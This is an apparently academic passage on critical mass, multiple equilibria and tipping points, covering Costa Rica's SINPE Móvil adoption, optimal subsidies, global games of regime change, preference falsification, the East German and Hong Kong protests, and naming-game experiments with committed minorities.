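When people expect more users, their adoption threshold falls, so more of them adopt. Alvarez and colleagues use this to find the highest and lowest equilibria. They first guess that everyone always has the app, compute the thresholds and the resulting adoption path, and use that path as the next guess. Each round lowers the path until it settles at the highest equilibrium. Starting from the guess that nobody ever has the app leads to the lowest one. If the two are the same, there is only one equilibrium. Otherwise,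 any others lie between them. The proof covers a version of the model with small time steps and a finite horizon.

### Stationary states and critical mass

The stationary states are easiest to find when each person's z is fixed. Someone at the threshold just breaks even, so z̄(a + kx) = ρc. Everyone above the threshold has the app, so x = 1 − z̄. Together these give

(1 − x)(a + kx) = ρc

In the $20 example, the right side is 1.6 and the solutions are 20% and 60%. Zero is also a stationary state, because even the most eager person would gain only $1 a year as the sole user and needs $1.60 a year to justify adopting. The two positive states merge in a fold when the cost reaches $22.50, and neither exists above that cost.

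These states still exist when z varies slowly. Alvarez and colleagues tested their stability by giving the app to a few extra people. The effect wore off near the high state and grew near the low state, so the high state is stable and the low one is unstable, as in the app example from the first section. Near the high state, the effect lasted longer if the recipients had little use for the app, because people with more use for it would soon have adopted it anyway.

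Foresight changes the meaning of critical mass, however. Suppose everyone expects nobody new to adopt and existing users to leave at 2% a year. If z is fixed, the keenest person values the app at 1/0.08 + 5x/0.10 dollars, which is less than $20 when x is below 15%. Below that share, pessimism is self-fulfilling. But optimism can be self-fulfilling too. Starting from zero, if everyone with z above 0.4 adopts at once, the share jumps to 60% and none of them regrets it. Alvarez and colleagues' critical mass is the share below which a path with no further adoption is possible, though adoption can still succeed from there.

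Their critical mass increases with the variability of z, because a person who has a lot of use for the app today is then less likely to still need it later. In the example, it rises from 15% toward 55%.

### Why people wait

With fixed z, the model has no gradual adoption. People would rather wait than join early, but they have no reason to keep waiting once the others have joined, so everyone who will adopt does so at the same time.

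Changing benefits spread adoption out over time. Someone whose z is high today has a reason to adopt today, while others wait for their own benefit to rise or for the network to grow. Because nobody can recover the adoption cost, people also wait until their benefit is above the break-even level. When z varies only a little, the margin above break-even is about σ/√(2ρ). For σ = 0.02 in the $20 example, this raises the threshold at 60% adoption from 0.40 to about 0.45.

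The stable share doesn't necessarily fall as a result. Some people adopt when their z is high and keep the app after z drops, so the population comes to include users who wouldn't adopt now.

### Costa Rica's payment app

The Central Bank of Costa Rica launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money by mobile phone, in May 2015. By 2021 over 60% of adults used it, and its transfers were worth about 10% of GDP. Alvarez and colleagues linked records of every transaction to official data on people's relatives, employers and neighbourhoods. About 72% of transactions were between people who shared at least one of these ties.

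People used the app more as it spread among their contacts. But that could happen without any influence between them, for example if a bank advertised in one neighbourhood. The researchers therefore looked at workers who suddenly got new colleagues after losing their jobs in mass layoffs, in which a firm with at least 50 employees cut its workforce by 30% or more.

Workers without the app were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it within six months if the adoption share at their new firm was 10 points higher than at their old one. They might have just heard about the app from colleagues, so the researchers also studied 1,554 workers who already had it. For these workers, a 10-point increase in their colleagues' adoption share was associated with roughly 10% more transactions. This estimate was about two and a half times as large before the researchers controlled for wages, dates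 and past use, so differences between workers and firms explained much of the raw association.

Crouzet's discussion of *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* points out that workers don't choose their new firms at random, which may explain some of the remaining correlation between their app use and their new colleagues'. If young people use payment apps more and tend to work together, someone who moves to a younger firm could use the app more without being influenced by the new colleagues. The layoffs reduce workers' choice over when they move, but not over where they go.

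Based on the estimates, Alvarez and colleagues set k at twice a, so that a user gains three times as much when everyone has the app as when nobody else does. Only about 5% of adults knew of the app two years after launch, so they explained the slow start by adding a Bass-style process in which people hear about the app from those who already know of it. The calibrated model predicts that 93% of people in the median neighbourhood will eventually adopt.

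Usage has continued to grow, and by 2025 over 80% of Costa Ricans older than 15 were active users, according to Douglas Araujo. That fits the forecast, but a model based on contact alone could also have predicted further growth. Better evidence that the threshold moves is that early adopters had higher wages and used the app more than later adopters. In a version of the model with learning but no complementarity, the threshold stays constant.

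### The optimal subsidy

Because of the network externality, too few people adopt on their own. Alvarez and colleagues show that the best policy pays every user

k × (adoption share) × (average z among users)

per year. This is what one more user is worth to the others, the same principle as Dong and Wu's permanent transfer to financial institutions. The payment is the same for everyone, so the government doesn't have to know each person's z.

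In the $20 example with fixed z, the payment at full adoption would be 5 × 1 × 0.5, or $2.50 a year. This exceeds the $1.60 needed to cover the adoption cost, so even someone with no personal use for the app should have it, because others gain from being able to pay them. Without the subsidy, 40% of people don't adopt the app even in the high state.

The optimal subsidy for SINPE Móvil also leads to universal adoption, and Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) retain this conclusion in a revised version of the paper. The subsidy starts low and rises because each new user adds more value when there are more people on the app to pay. It would have made little difference in the first three years, since few people knew about the app. By early 2021, it would have raised adoption by more than 30 percentage points.

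This depends on the complementarity being real. If users only told each other about the app, as in the learning-only version of the model, the optimal subsidy would be zero. The evidence from existing users therefore matters more for the policy than the evidence on new adopters, which learning could also explain.

In *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy*, Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026) study firms that pay to catch up with an advancing technology. The optimal policy in their model consists of two subsidies that stay constant rather than rise, one to offset market power and the other to encourage adoption.

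A smaller subsidy may be enough to rule out failure. With the calibrated values for Costa Rica, the formula gives a critical mass just below zero, so someone would adopt even if they expected nobody else to. But if the adoption cost were a few percent higher, a path with no adoption would also be an equilibrium. Alvarez and colleagues think El Salvador's Chivo Wallet may have been in that position. About 70% of people knew about the app seven months after its launch, and the government gave each new user $30 in bitcoin, yet adoption stayed low. In the model, a larger permanent subsidy could have ruled out failure. But Salvadorans may also have distrusted bitcoin, in which case a subsidy would have had to overcome that distrust as well as the coordination problem.

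Money isn't the only way to encourage adoption. In *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues compare SINPE Móvil and Brazil's Pix, which both reached nearly all income groups within five years, with Mexico's CoDi, which did not. They attribute the two successes to low adoption costs, strong network effects, coordination among providers and early publicity.

### History against expectations

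When several paths are possible, the past may decide between them, or people's expectations may. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman worked out when each happens. Let q be the present value of participating instead of staying out, and let people join or leave gradually in proportion to it. Then

dx/dt = s·q

dq/dt = ρq − B(x − x\*)

where s measures how quickly people respond, x\* is the share at which both options are equally good, and B is how much the yearly advantage of participating grows with x.

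If ρ² is greater than 4Bs, the starting share determines the outcome. A population that starts above x\* rises and one that starts below it falls, as in the models without foresight. If ρ² is smaller, the solutions spiral outward from x\*. Every starting share in some range around x\* then has one path leading up and another leading down, and the population follows whichever one people expect. Outside that range, the starting share still determines the outcome.

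History alone determines the outcome only if people switch very slowly. With x\* at one half, even the largest possible gain must attract no more than ρ/8 of the population per year, or 1% when ρ is 8%. So if a technology could spread through a city within a decade, expectations about its adoption can be self-fulfilling, at least from some starting shares. Kiminori Matsuyama reached a similar conclusion the same year about economies where people make a lifelong choice between farming and industry.

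Hajek and Livesay give an example in which the number of equilibria depends on how long the game lasts. Players choose between two states. Each player incurs a penalty equal to the share of others in the opposite state, and switching takes effort. The population starts evenly split. If the game lasts less than about 1.57 time units, an even split throughout is the only equilibrium. A game lasting three units has three equilibria, and one lasting five units has five, including two in which the majority is first in one state and later in the other. If players also switch involuntarily at a rate of at least one half, only the even split remains, however long the game lasts.

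*Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (2024) found only one equilibrium in its simulated markets when complementarity was weak or strong, and several when it was in between.

### Which solutions a finite population can reach

Some of these equilibria may exist only in an infinite population. With a finite number of players, Hajek and Livesay's game has exactly one equilibrium in which players base their choices on the current numbers in each state. Hajek and Livesay prove that if the population's behaviour approaches a definite path as the number of players grows, that path solves the mean field game, provided there is some involuntary switching. They conjecture that the path must also be stable, meaning that if players' expectations are slightly wrong, the resulting behaviour is closer to the equilibrium than those expectations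 were.

*Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (Nutz, San Martin and Tan, 2019) studies a game modelled on bank runs. Depositors receive private signals about when the bank will fail, and each withdrawal makes staying less attractive to the rest. In equilibrium, the share who have left at any moment equals the share who want to leave given how many already have, so the equilibria are the fixed points of a response curve.

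By the slope test, large finite games have equilibria that approach the mean-field solution if the slope is below 1. If the slope is clearly above 1, a large finite group has an equilibrium near that solution for some random draws of the signals but not for others. At a slope of exactly 1, either can happen. The critical mass is therefore not a reliable prediction for a large finite group, even without disturbances.

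This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because both stable solutions pass the test. It also limits a common justification for mean field games, which is that in many models, following a mean-field solution is almost optimal for each member of a large group. Nutz and colleagues stress that a true equilibrium of the finite game may look quite different from the mean-field solution.

### Common shocks

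In 2000 David Frankel and Ady Pauzner showed that random fluctuations affecting everyone can leave only one equilibrium. In their model, the benefit of participating depends on the share of people who participate and on an outside condition, such as a price, that varies randomly. People can change their choice only occasionally. The condition can become so favourable that participating is best whatever others do, or so unfavourable that staying out is best whatever others do.

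Suppose the condition is just short of the favourable extreme. It may soon cross over, and a person who stays out now could be stuck outside when everyone else joins, so participating is already the better choice. Because others can work this out too, participating is also better under slightly less favourable conditions, and so on. The same reasoning extends the region for staying out from the unfavourable extreme. The two regions meet at a boundary, and only one choice makes sense at any point on either side.

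The boundary has a simple form when the shocks are very small. Suppose participating is worth x − m more per year than staying out, so that people who ignore the future join when x exceeds m. At the boundary, a tiny shock can push the population either way. It goes up with probability 1 − x and down with probability x, in proportion to how fast people would join or leave. Averaging the future benefits over both possibilities, people join if

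½ + (x − ½)·r/(r + 2λ) > m

where r is the interest rate and λ is how often people revise per year. The table uses r = 5% and m = 0.4.

| How often people revise | Weight on the current share | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2% | none |
| Every 20 years | 33% | 20% |
| Every 50 years | 56% | 32% |
| Any interval, if they ignore the future | 100% | 40% |

If people revise often, they join whenever m is below about one half, almost regardless of the current share. Participating is then the risk-dominant option. Random errors also eventually lead a finite population to it, but only after an extremely long wait, whereas forward-looking people move to it within a few revisions.

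The SINPE Móvil model includes only individual changes in benefit, which average out across a large population, and it can have several equilibria. Crouzet contrasts it with a model of India's demonetisation that has only common shocks and a single equilibrium. Common shocks can make many people adopt or abandon a technology suddenly, whereas individual changes produce gradual adoption. When there are several equilibria, a brief push from the government can change which one people expect, but when there is only one, the government has to change the conditions or the share of users.

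### Rational, herding and inert consumers

Many people don't make such calculations. Vyas, Devaraj and Kavitha (2026), in *Balancing Morality and Economics*, model the choice between a clean technology and a cheaper polluting one in a population with three types of consumers. Rational consumers weigh the extra price against moral pressure, herding consumers follow the majority, and inert consumers resist the new technology.

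Moral pressure is strongest when the population is evenly divided. With few clean users, hardly anyone feels obliged to join them, and with many, there is little pressure on those who remain. A rational consumer chooses the clean technology when

2x(1 − x)M > P

where P is its extra price and M measures how much people care about the moral issue. If everyone is rational and P is 0.32M, the critical mass is 20% and the stable high share is 80%. If P is at least half of M, clean use always falls to zero.

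Herding can sustain adoption even at that price. If 60% of people follow the majority and the other 40% are rational, 60% adoption is stable however expensive the clean technology is, because the followers are themselves a majority. Zero adoption is also stable, so a campaign would first have to win over a majority. Inert consumers limit what a campaign can achieve, and if there are enough of them, adoption falls to zero even when moral pressure would otherwise sustain it.

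Adding a cost for environmental damage didn't change the stable outcomes, even when rational consumers were extremely sensitive to the damage. One person's purchase has almost no effect on total damage, so caring about it gives that person little reason to pay more.

The "rational" consumers in this model consider only current adoption. But Vyas and colleagues assume that people choose once and don't go back, as they might with solar panels or an electric car, and the future matters most for choices like these. People who expect moral pressure to grow could buy before the critical mass is reached, and those who expect it to fade could wait even after that point. The model may therefore be more reliable about which adoption shares are stable than about which one the population reaches.

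### How much foresight is realistic

A mean field game assumes that people can predict the adoption share at every future date, but some of its predictions hold under much weaker assumptions. In *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, Adlakha and Johari (2010) study equilibria in which players respond only to the long-run average behaviour of others. They prove that players who learn shortsightedly still reach the highest and lowest of these equilibria. These long-run states can therefore be realistic even if nobody foresees the path to them. Foresight matters more for predictions about timing, or about a population that escapes low adoption because everyone expects it to.

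Those predictions look doubtful if people don't know how many others have adopted. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (*The Innovation Race*, 2025) asked around 3,000 Italian firms about their competitors' use of robotics and artificial intelligence, then gave a random half the true figures. Most firms had substantially underestimated current adoption. The information raised firms' expectations of competitors' future adoption and their own plans to adopt robotics, but had no significant effect on their plans to adopt artificial intelligence.

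The firms connected present adoption with future adoption, and for robotics their stated plans reflected this. But they began with badly mistaken beliefs, whereas a mean field game assumes correct ones. Forward-looking models can still be useful without perfect foresight. The model of household decisions about solar panels forecast adoption much better than the Bass model did. A household can work out whether panels will pay for themselves mainly from prices and subsidies, but a person choosing a payment app has the much harder task of predicting what everyone else will do. Publishing accurate adoption figures might help that person as much as a small subsidy.

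## Free-riding, hidden preferences and private information

A worker who stays at work during a successful strike gets the same pay rise as the strikers, whereas a person who never installs the payment app gets nothing from it, however many others use it. When non-participants share the benefit, a high turnout can give people a reason to stay out, because the action may succeed without them.

Economists call such benefits public goods. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) recounts how Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) challenged the accepted view that people who pursue their own interests will also pursue their group's. Suppose a new law would be worth $1,000 to each of a million workers, and a day of lobbying costs each of them $100. If they all lobby, the law is certain to pass, and each gains ten times what they spend. But if each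 person's day of lobbying adds one in a million to the chance of success, that person's expected gain from it is a tenth of a cent, far less than the $100 it costs. In a group of five, where each person adds one in five, the expected gain is $200, which exceeds the cost.

Olson therefore expected large groups to fail unless they offered rewards that only participants received, such as prestige. Gordon Tullock applied the argument to revolutions in 1971. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) reviews fifty years of attempts to explain why anyone joins one.

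Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver replied in a series of papers that began in 1985. They pointed out that people differ in how much they care and how much they can give, so a few committed or wealthy members may provide a good that the average member would not. They call these people the critical mass, a term used elsewhere for the unstable fixed point. If the first contributions achieve the most, these few provide the good and the others free-ride. If the first contributions achieve little but make later ones more effective, the few can make the early contributions and draw the others in. Marwell and Oliver also disputed Olson's claim about size, because when a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to contain enough people willing to pay for it.

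### A public good with a threshold

A model with a fixed threshold shows when others' contributions encourage a person to contribute and when they discourage it. Suppose people meet in random groups of N, and everyone in a group receives a benefit B if at least M members contribute. Each contributor gives up c whether or not the group reaches M contributors.

One person's contribution changes the result only if exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. When a share x of the population contributes, the probability of this is

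π(x) = C(N−1, M−1) · x^(M−1) · (1 − x)^(N−M)

Contributing is therefore worth B·π(x) − c more than not contributing.

Now suppose that people occasionally compare themselves with someone chosen at random and copy that person if the other choice pays better, with a probability proportional to the difference. Contributors meet non-contributors at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), so with a suitable unit of time

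dx/dt = x(1 − x)[B·π(x) − c]

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model the spread of traits. Shares of 0 and 1 are fixed points because nobody can copy a choice that no one makes. The other fixed points are the shares x at which π(x) = c/B.

In groups of five that need three contributors, π(x) is 6x²(1 − x)². If c/B = 0.2, π(x) equals c/B when about 24% or 76% of the population contributes. Between these shares, contributing has a higher expected payoff than free-riding, so 24% is the critical mass and 76% is stable. π(x) peaks at 0.375 when x = 50%. If c/B is above 0.375, free-riding always has the higher expected payoff, and contribution dies out in any mixed population.

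Until 50% of people contribute, each extra contributor makes the next one more likely to be decisive, so contributions are complements. Above 50%, more and more groups already have enough contributors, so contributions become substitutes. At the stable share of 76%, 91% of groups succeed. The average payoff would be highest if 91% of people contributed, but above 76% each person does better by not contributing.

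The pattern depends on how many contributors a group needs:

| Contributors needed in a group of five (c/B = 0.2) | Critical mass | Stable shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 3 | 24% | 0% and 76% |
| 5 | 67% | 0% and 100% |

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, find these patterns quickly by listing what a person gains from contributing when 0, 1, 2 and so on of the others contribute, then counting the sign changes. If three contributors are needed, the gains are −c, −c, B − c, −c and −c. The sign changes twice, so there are either two fixed points between 0 and 1 or none, except in the borderline case where the two merge. A single sign change always gives exactly one such point. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) also finds both stable coexistence and a critical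 mass in a wider family of public goods games.

The critical mass disappears if contributors pay only when their group succeeds, as in a crowdfunding campaign that refunds everyone if it misses its target. Peña and colleagues show that a single stable mixture remains, provided the group doesn't need every member to contribute. In the example, contribution rises to about 77% from any starting level above zero. The refund hardly changes the stable share, but it removes the risk of contributing in vain that otherwise keeps people from starting.

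### Collective risk and group size

In 2011 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco used a similar model for problems such as climate change, in which people contribute to avoid a loss. If too few members of a group contribute, a disaster occurs with probability r, and each member loses the value of their endowment. The equation is the same, with B equal to r times the endowment. If contributing costs a fraction c of the endowment, contribution can persist only when c/r is below the peak of π(x).

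The table assumes that a group needs 60% of its members to contribute and that contributing costs 10% of the endowment.

| Group size | Highest chance of being decisive | Lowest risk at which contribution can persist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 50 | 12% | 87% |
| 100 | 8% | none |

Santos and Pacheco concluded that people are most likely to avoid the disaster when they decide in small groups and the risk is high. That favours many local climate agreements over a single global one. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) likewise finds that smaller groups favour cooperation, other things being equal.

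But this result holds only if the number of contributors needed grows with the group. If three are enough in a group of any size, a member's highest possible chance of being decisive never falls below 27%. Olson's pessimism about large groups therefore applies better to a general strike than to a lawsuit that a handful of people could fund.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the group-size result. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* (2016) reports an experiment in which larger groups contributed less and missed their target more often unless free-riders were certain to be fined. Fines worked only when they were very likely.

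The model also treats the risk as fixed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* argues that people's perception of risk will change as countries adopt policies. If early success made the danger seem smaller, contributors would have less reason to continue.

### Hidden preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumes that people free-ride. One person has so little influence on a revolution that people ignore the outcome when they decide which side to support in public. They consider how much they dislike misrepresenting their own views and how others will treat them, which depends on how many people support each side.

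Let v be a person's private view, from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and let S be the share of people who publicly support the opposition. In a simple version of the model, opposition supporters receive a social reward of S and government supporters receive 1 − S. Each person also loses an amount equal to the distance between their private view and their public position. A person supports the opposition if

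S − (1 − v) > (1 − S) − v

which simplifies to v > 1 − S. Someone with a private view of 0.9 joins once more than 10% of others have. This is a threshold like those in the riot model, but it depends on social rewards as well as opinions. If everyone's view is 0.9, nearly the whole country dislikes the government and nobody opposes it in public.

A government can therefore become fragile without any visible sign. In one of Kuran's examples, the critical mass is 50% and the high fixed point is 80%. The opposition then gets better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with foreign money, which lowers the critical mass to 20% and raises the high fixed point to 100%. Kuran defines *revolutionary potential* as the size of the possible jump minus the push needed to start it, so it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while public support for the government stays unanimous.

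This could explain why revolutions surprise even the people with the most at stake. Kuran reports that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before he fell, and that Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah could be toppled. Afterwards, people can safely describe their old grievances, which makes the revolution look inevitable.

Surprise alone is weak evidence for the theory, because a sudden change in people's private views would also surprise observers. Measuring hidden opinions directly gives better evidence. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues did this with Hong Kong students in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), using a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without a sensitive statement gives an estimate of how many people agree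 with it. When asked directly, 22% of students supported violence in pursuit of political rights, but the list experiment gave an estimate of about 39%. About 47% supported Hong Kong's independence when asked directly, and the list experiment found no significant difference, so these students hid some of their views but not their opposition to the government.

### Turnout as information

In 1953 the East German government violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people, and mass demonstrations disappeared for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* From 25 September, people in the city demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that turnout peaked at over 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

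Kuran's theory can explain the growth of the East German marches: people felt safer and more welcome in a larger crowd. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, argues instead that people learned from the turnout how bad the regime was. Each East German knew their own experience of the regime but not how many others had suffered. Since marching was risky, a large crowd was evidence that many people had suffered.

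In this theory, the effect of a demonstration depends on the gap between actual and expected turnout. A crowd of 10,000 when people expected 2,000 is more informative than a crowd of 50,000 when they expected 50,000. The presence of moderates is also more informative than that of committed dissidents, because moderates come out only if something is seriously wrong, while dissidents would protest against almost any government.

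The two accounts differ most clearly on what happens after protests peak. If people march because others do, a large crowd should sustain itself, but if they march to reveal something, they have less reason to continue once everyone knows it. Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991 and found that the protests slowly died out as they had less left to reveal. This fits the informational theory, though many marchers also stopped because they had got what they wanted.

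Lohmann's 1997 article also shows that free-riding need not reduce turnout to zero. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, and three of them must revolt to achieve it. Each person privately knows their own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If each of the others takes part with probability x, a person is decisive with probability 36x²(1 − x)⁷. People take part if their cost is below this probability, so the formula is also the response curve. Its fixed points are 0, 3.6% and 28%, and by the slope test 3.6% is the critical mass. At 28%, the revolt succeeds 57% of the time, even though everyone is selfish and judges their own influence correctly.

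This explanation is much less convincing for a crowd of 300,000, where one person is almost never decisive, and Lohmann concedes that crowds this large are a challenge for the theory. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and colleagues suggested that protesters overestimate their own influence. They surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their actions would make a difference. Lohmann objected that these people already knew the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that survey data are better evidence of what protesters thought than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. In the ten-person example, however, overestimating one's influence by 10% raises the high fixed point only from 28% to 30%.

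### Private signals about a regime's strength

In Leipzig, people could watch the crowd grow from week to week, but sometimes everyone has to decide at the same time, with only a rough idea of how strong the regime is. Economists analyse such cases as *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993.

Suppose a regime of strength θ falls if at least a share θ of people attack it. Each attacker loses c, between 0 and 1, whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. If everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. Either everyone attacks and the regime falls, or nobody attacks and it survives.

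Now give each person a private signal equal to θ plus a small random error. Before receiving it, people consider every strength equally likely. They attack if their signal is below some cutoff s\*, and the regime falls if its strength is below some level θ\*. Two conditions determine these values:

1. At strength θ\*, just enough people attack to bring the regime down. The probability that a signal is below s\*, which is the probability that an error is below s\* − θ\*, must therefore equal θ\*.
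2. A person whose signal is exactly s\* is indifferent, so for that person the probability that the regime falls must equal c. The regime falls if θ is below θ\*, which means that this person's error is above s\* − θ\*.

An error is either below s\* − θ\* or above it, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore θ\* + c = 1, and

θ\* = 1 − c

If attacking costs 0.4, regimes weaker than 0.6 fall. A regime of strength 0.8 survives, even though an attack by everyone would bring it down and leave every attacker better off. With other prior beliefs, the result holds in the limit as signals become very precise, because precise signals outweigh those beliefs.

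This is because a person whose signal is at the cutoff cannot tell whether most other signals are higher or lower, and so considers every possible turnout equally likely. For that person, the regime falls with probability 1 − θ. A little private uncertainty therefore leaves only one equilibrium, much as common shocks did for forward-looking adopters.

Public information can bring the other equilibria back. Suppose everyone also reads the same report on the regime's strength, and the errors in the report and in the private signals are normally distributed. There is certain to be only one equilibrium if

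σ_private ≤ √(2π) · σ_public²

where each σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the report's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, those of the private signals can be no larger than 0.025. If they are also 0.1, the cost is 0.5 and the report puts the regime's strength at 0.5, then a regime of almost any strength between 0 and 1 can either fall or survive, depending on what people expect.

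The report matters so much because each reader knows that everyone else has read it, so readers can use it to predict what others will do as well as to judge how strong the regime is. When private signals are imprecise, people rely mainly on the report, and they can all interpret it as a reason to attack or all as a reason to stay home. A published crowd count may therefore be more dangerous to a government than the same information spread by private conversation.

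Public violence can also convey information. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita models a revolutionary vanguard that attacks the regime openly before the rest of the population decides whether to mobilise. The model has several equilibria, but by assumption the vanguard cannot choose between them, so its violence affects mobilisation only through what people learn from it.

### Beliefs about turnout in Hong Kong

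In the global game, only attackers gain from the regime's fall, so there is no free-riding and a larger expected crowd always makes people more willing to join. Cantoni and colleagues tested this prediction before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked university students whether they planned to join it and what share of the other students in the study planned to. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, they told this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students.

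In Cantoni and colleagues' study, the figure raised expected turnout by 4.5 percentage points among students who had guessed too low and reduced it by 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high.

| Earlier guess | Marched, without the figure | Marched, after learning the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

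Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to march than they had guessed, and more likely after learning that fewer did. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. The students were probably not trying to please the researchers, because that would probably have made them more likely to march when they learned that more people planned to. But only 37 of the 1,234 students reported marching, and the effect among those who had guessed too low is only marginally significant.

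Cantoni and colleagues found some support for three explanations. Students may have seen a large turnout as a public good that others would provide, and more altruistic students were more likely to march. Students also believed that a larger protest was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, marching in a small protest may be a stronger signal of commitment. Among marchers, those who had learned that the protest would be smaller than they had thought had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views.

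If the response curve has a slope of −0.5, people's reactions to each other partly cancel a campaign's effect. A campaign that makes an extra 10% of people willing to march at any given turnout raises final turnout by only 10/1.5, or about 7 points. With a slope of +0.5, it would raise turnout by 20 points. Cantoni and colleagues caution against reading their estimate too literally, since the figure given to students also seems to have changed their beliefs about turnout in the rest of the city.

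Other studies find the opposite effect. In research that Cantoni and colleagues review, students in Chile were more likely to protest when their peers did, the spread of an online social network increased protest turnout in Russia, and the spread of mobile phones increased it in Africa. But people also learn through peers and phones when and where to meet and how bad conditions are, so these studies don't isolate the effect of expected turnout. Expecting a larger crowd could discourage people who are still more likely to protest overall because their friends told them about the protest.

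The sign could also differ between protests, or between levels of turnout in the same protest, as in the threshold public good. Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes to be more common in long-running movements under partly democratic governments, where missing one march matters little. Complements may dominate in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in the movement's defeat.

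In a long-running movement, one march can also affect turnout at the next. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend a protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. So even if a large crowd keeps some people at home that day, it might still increase turnout the following year.

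## Committed minorities in experiments with people and language models

Cantoni and colleagues could change what students in Hong Kong believed about turnout, but not turnout itself. In a small online group, researchers can change participation directly by planting a committed minority. The critical committed fraction is the share of the population that such a minority needs to overturn an established convention. Most attempts to measure it use a game in which players only have to agree on a name.

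### The naming game

In the naming game, players with no leader try to agree on a name for something. In the version with two names, A and B, each player knows one or both. At each step, a random speaker tells a random listener one of the names the speaker knows. If the listener doesn't know the name, they learn it. If they do, the two players have agreed, and both forget the other name.

Suppose everyone knows only B except for a committed minority, a share p of the population, who always say A and never learn B. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, worked out what happens in a large, well-mixed population. Let a and b be the shares of uncommitted players who know only A and only B, and let u be the share who know both. Then

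da/dt = u² + ua − ab + (3/2)pu

db/dt = u² + ub − ab − pb

The first two terms in each equation are the net gain from players who knew both names and agreed on one. The term ab counts players who knew one name and heard the other. Committed players teach A to players who know only B, which gives the term −pb. They also convert players who know both names, either by saying A to them or by hearing them say it. Players who know both say A half the time, so the coefficient is 3/2.

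With 5% committed, the population settles with about 89% knowing only B, 5% or 6% knowing both and 1% knowing only A. As the committed share p rises, this stable state and an unstable one approach each other and merge in a fold at p = 9.8%. About 65% of the population still knows only B just below that point, but everyone ends up with A just above it.

In a finite population, everyone eventually reaches A by chance even below the threshold, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. Above the threshold, it grows only logarithmically.

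Small changes to the rules move the threshold. According to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the threshold falls to about 7% when the listener alone forgets a name after an agreement. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014), Thompson, Szymanski and Lim added two adjustable parameters to the game and found that a threshold always remained. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds from 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a simulation with imperfect communication, and meetings in groups as well as pairs, in which a single committed person converted a population of 327.

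### Ten online groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, didn't know the size of their group, and earned nothing for reaching a group-wide consensus.

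Every group soon settled on a name. The researchers' confederates then began typing a different one, and kept typing it until the end.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25%. They assumed that people say the name most likely to match their partner's, judging from the last M names they have heard, rather than a random name they know. According to the supplementary materials, data from earlier experiments on the same website suggested that M was about 12.

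A one-line equation reproduces their result. Let w be the chance that a random speaker uses the new name, and C the committed share. At a fixed point,

w = C + (1 − C)·G(w)

where G(w) is the probability that the new name makes up most of the last 12 names a person has heard, with ties split evenly. When C is small, there is a fixed point with w only slightly above C. It disappears in a fold at C = 24.2%, when about 10% of the uncommitted people are using the new name. The simulations by Centola and colleagues gave the same 24.2%.

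The researchers ran five pairs of groups. The committed minority was below 25% in one group of each pair and at or above 25% in the other. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the groups with 25% to 27% committed, between 72% and 100% of the other players were using it, and in a group with 31% committed, all of them were. In one pair, the minority that failed had just one fewer member than the minority that succeeded.

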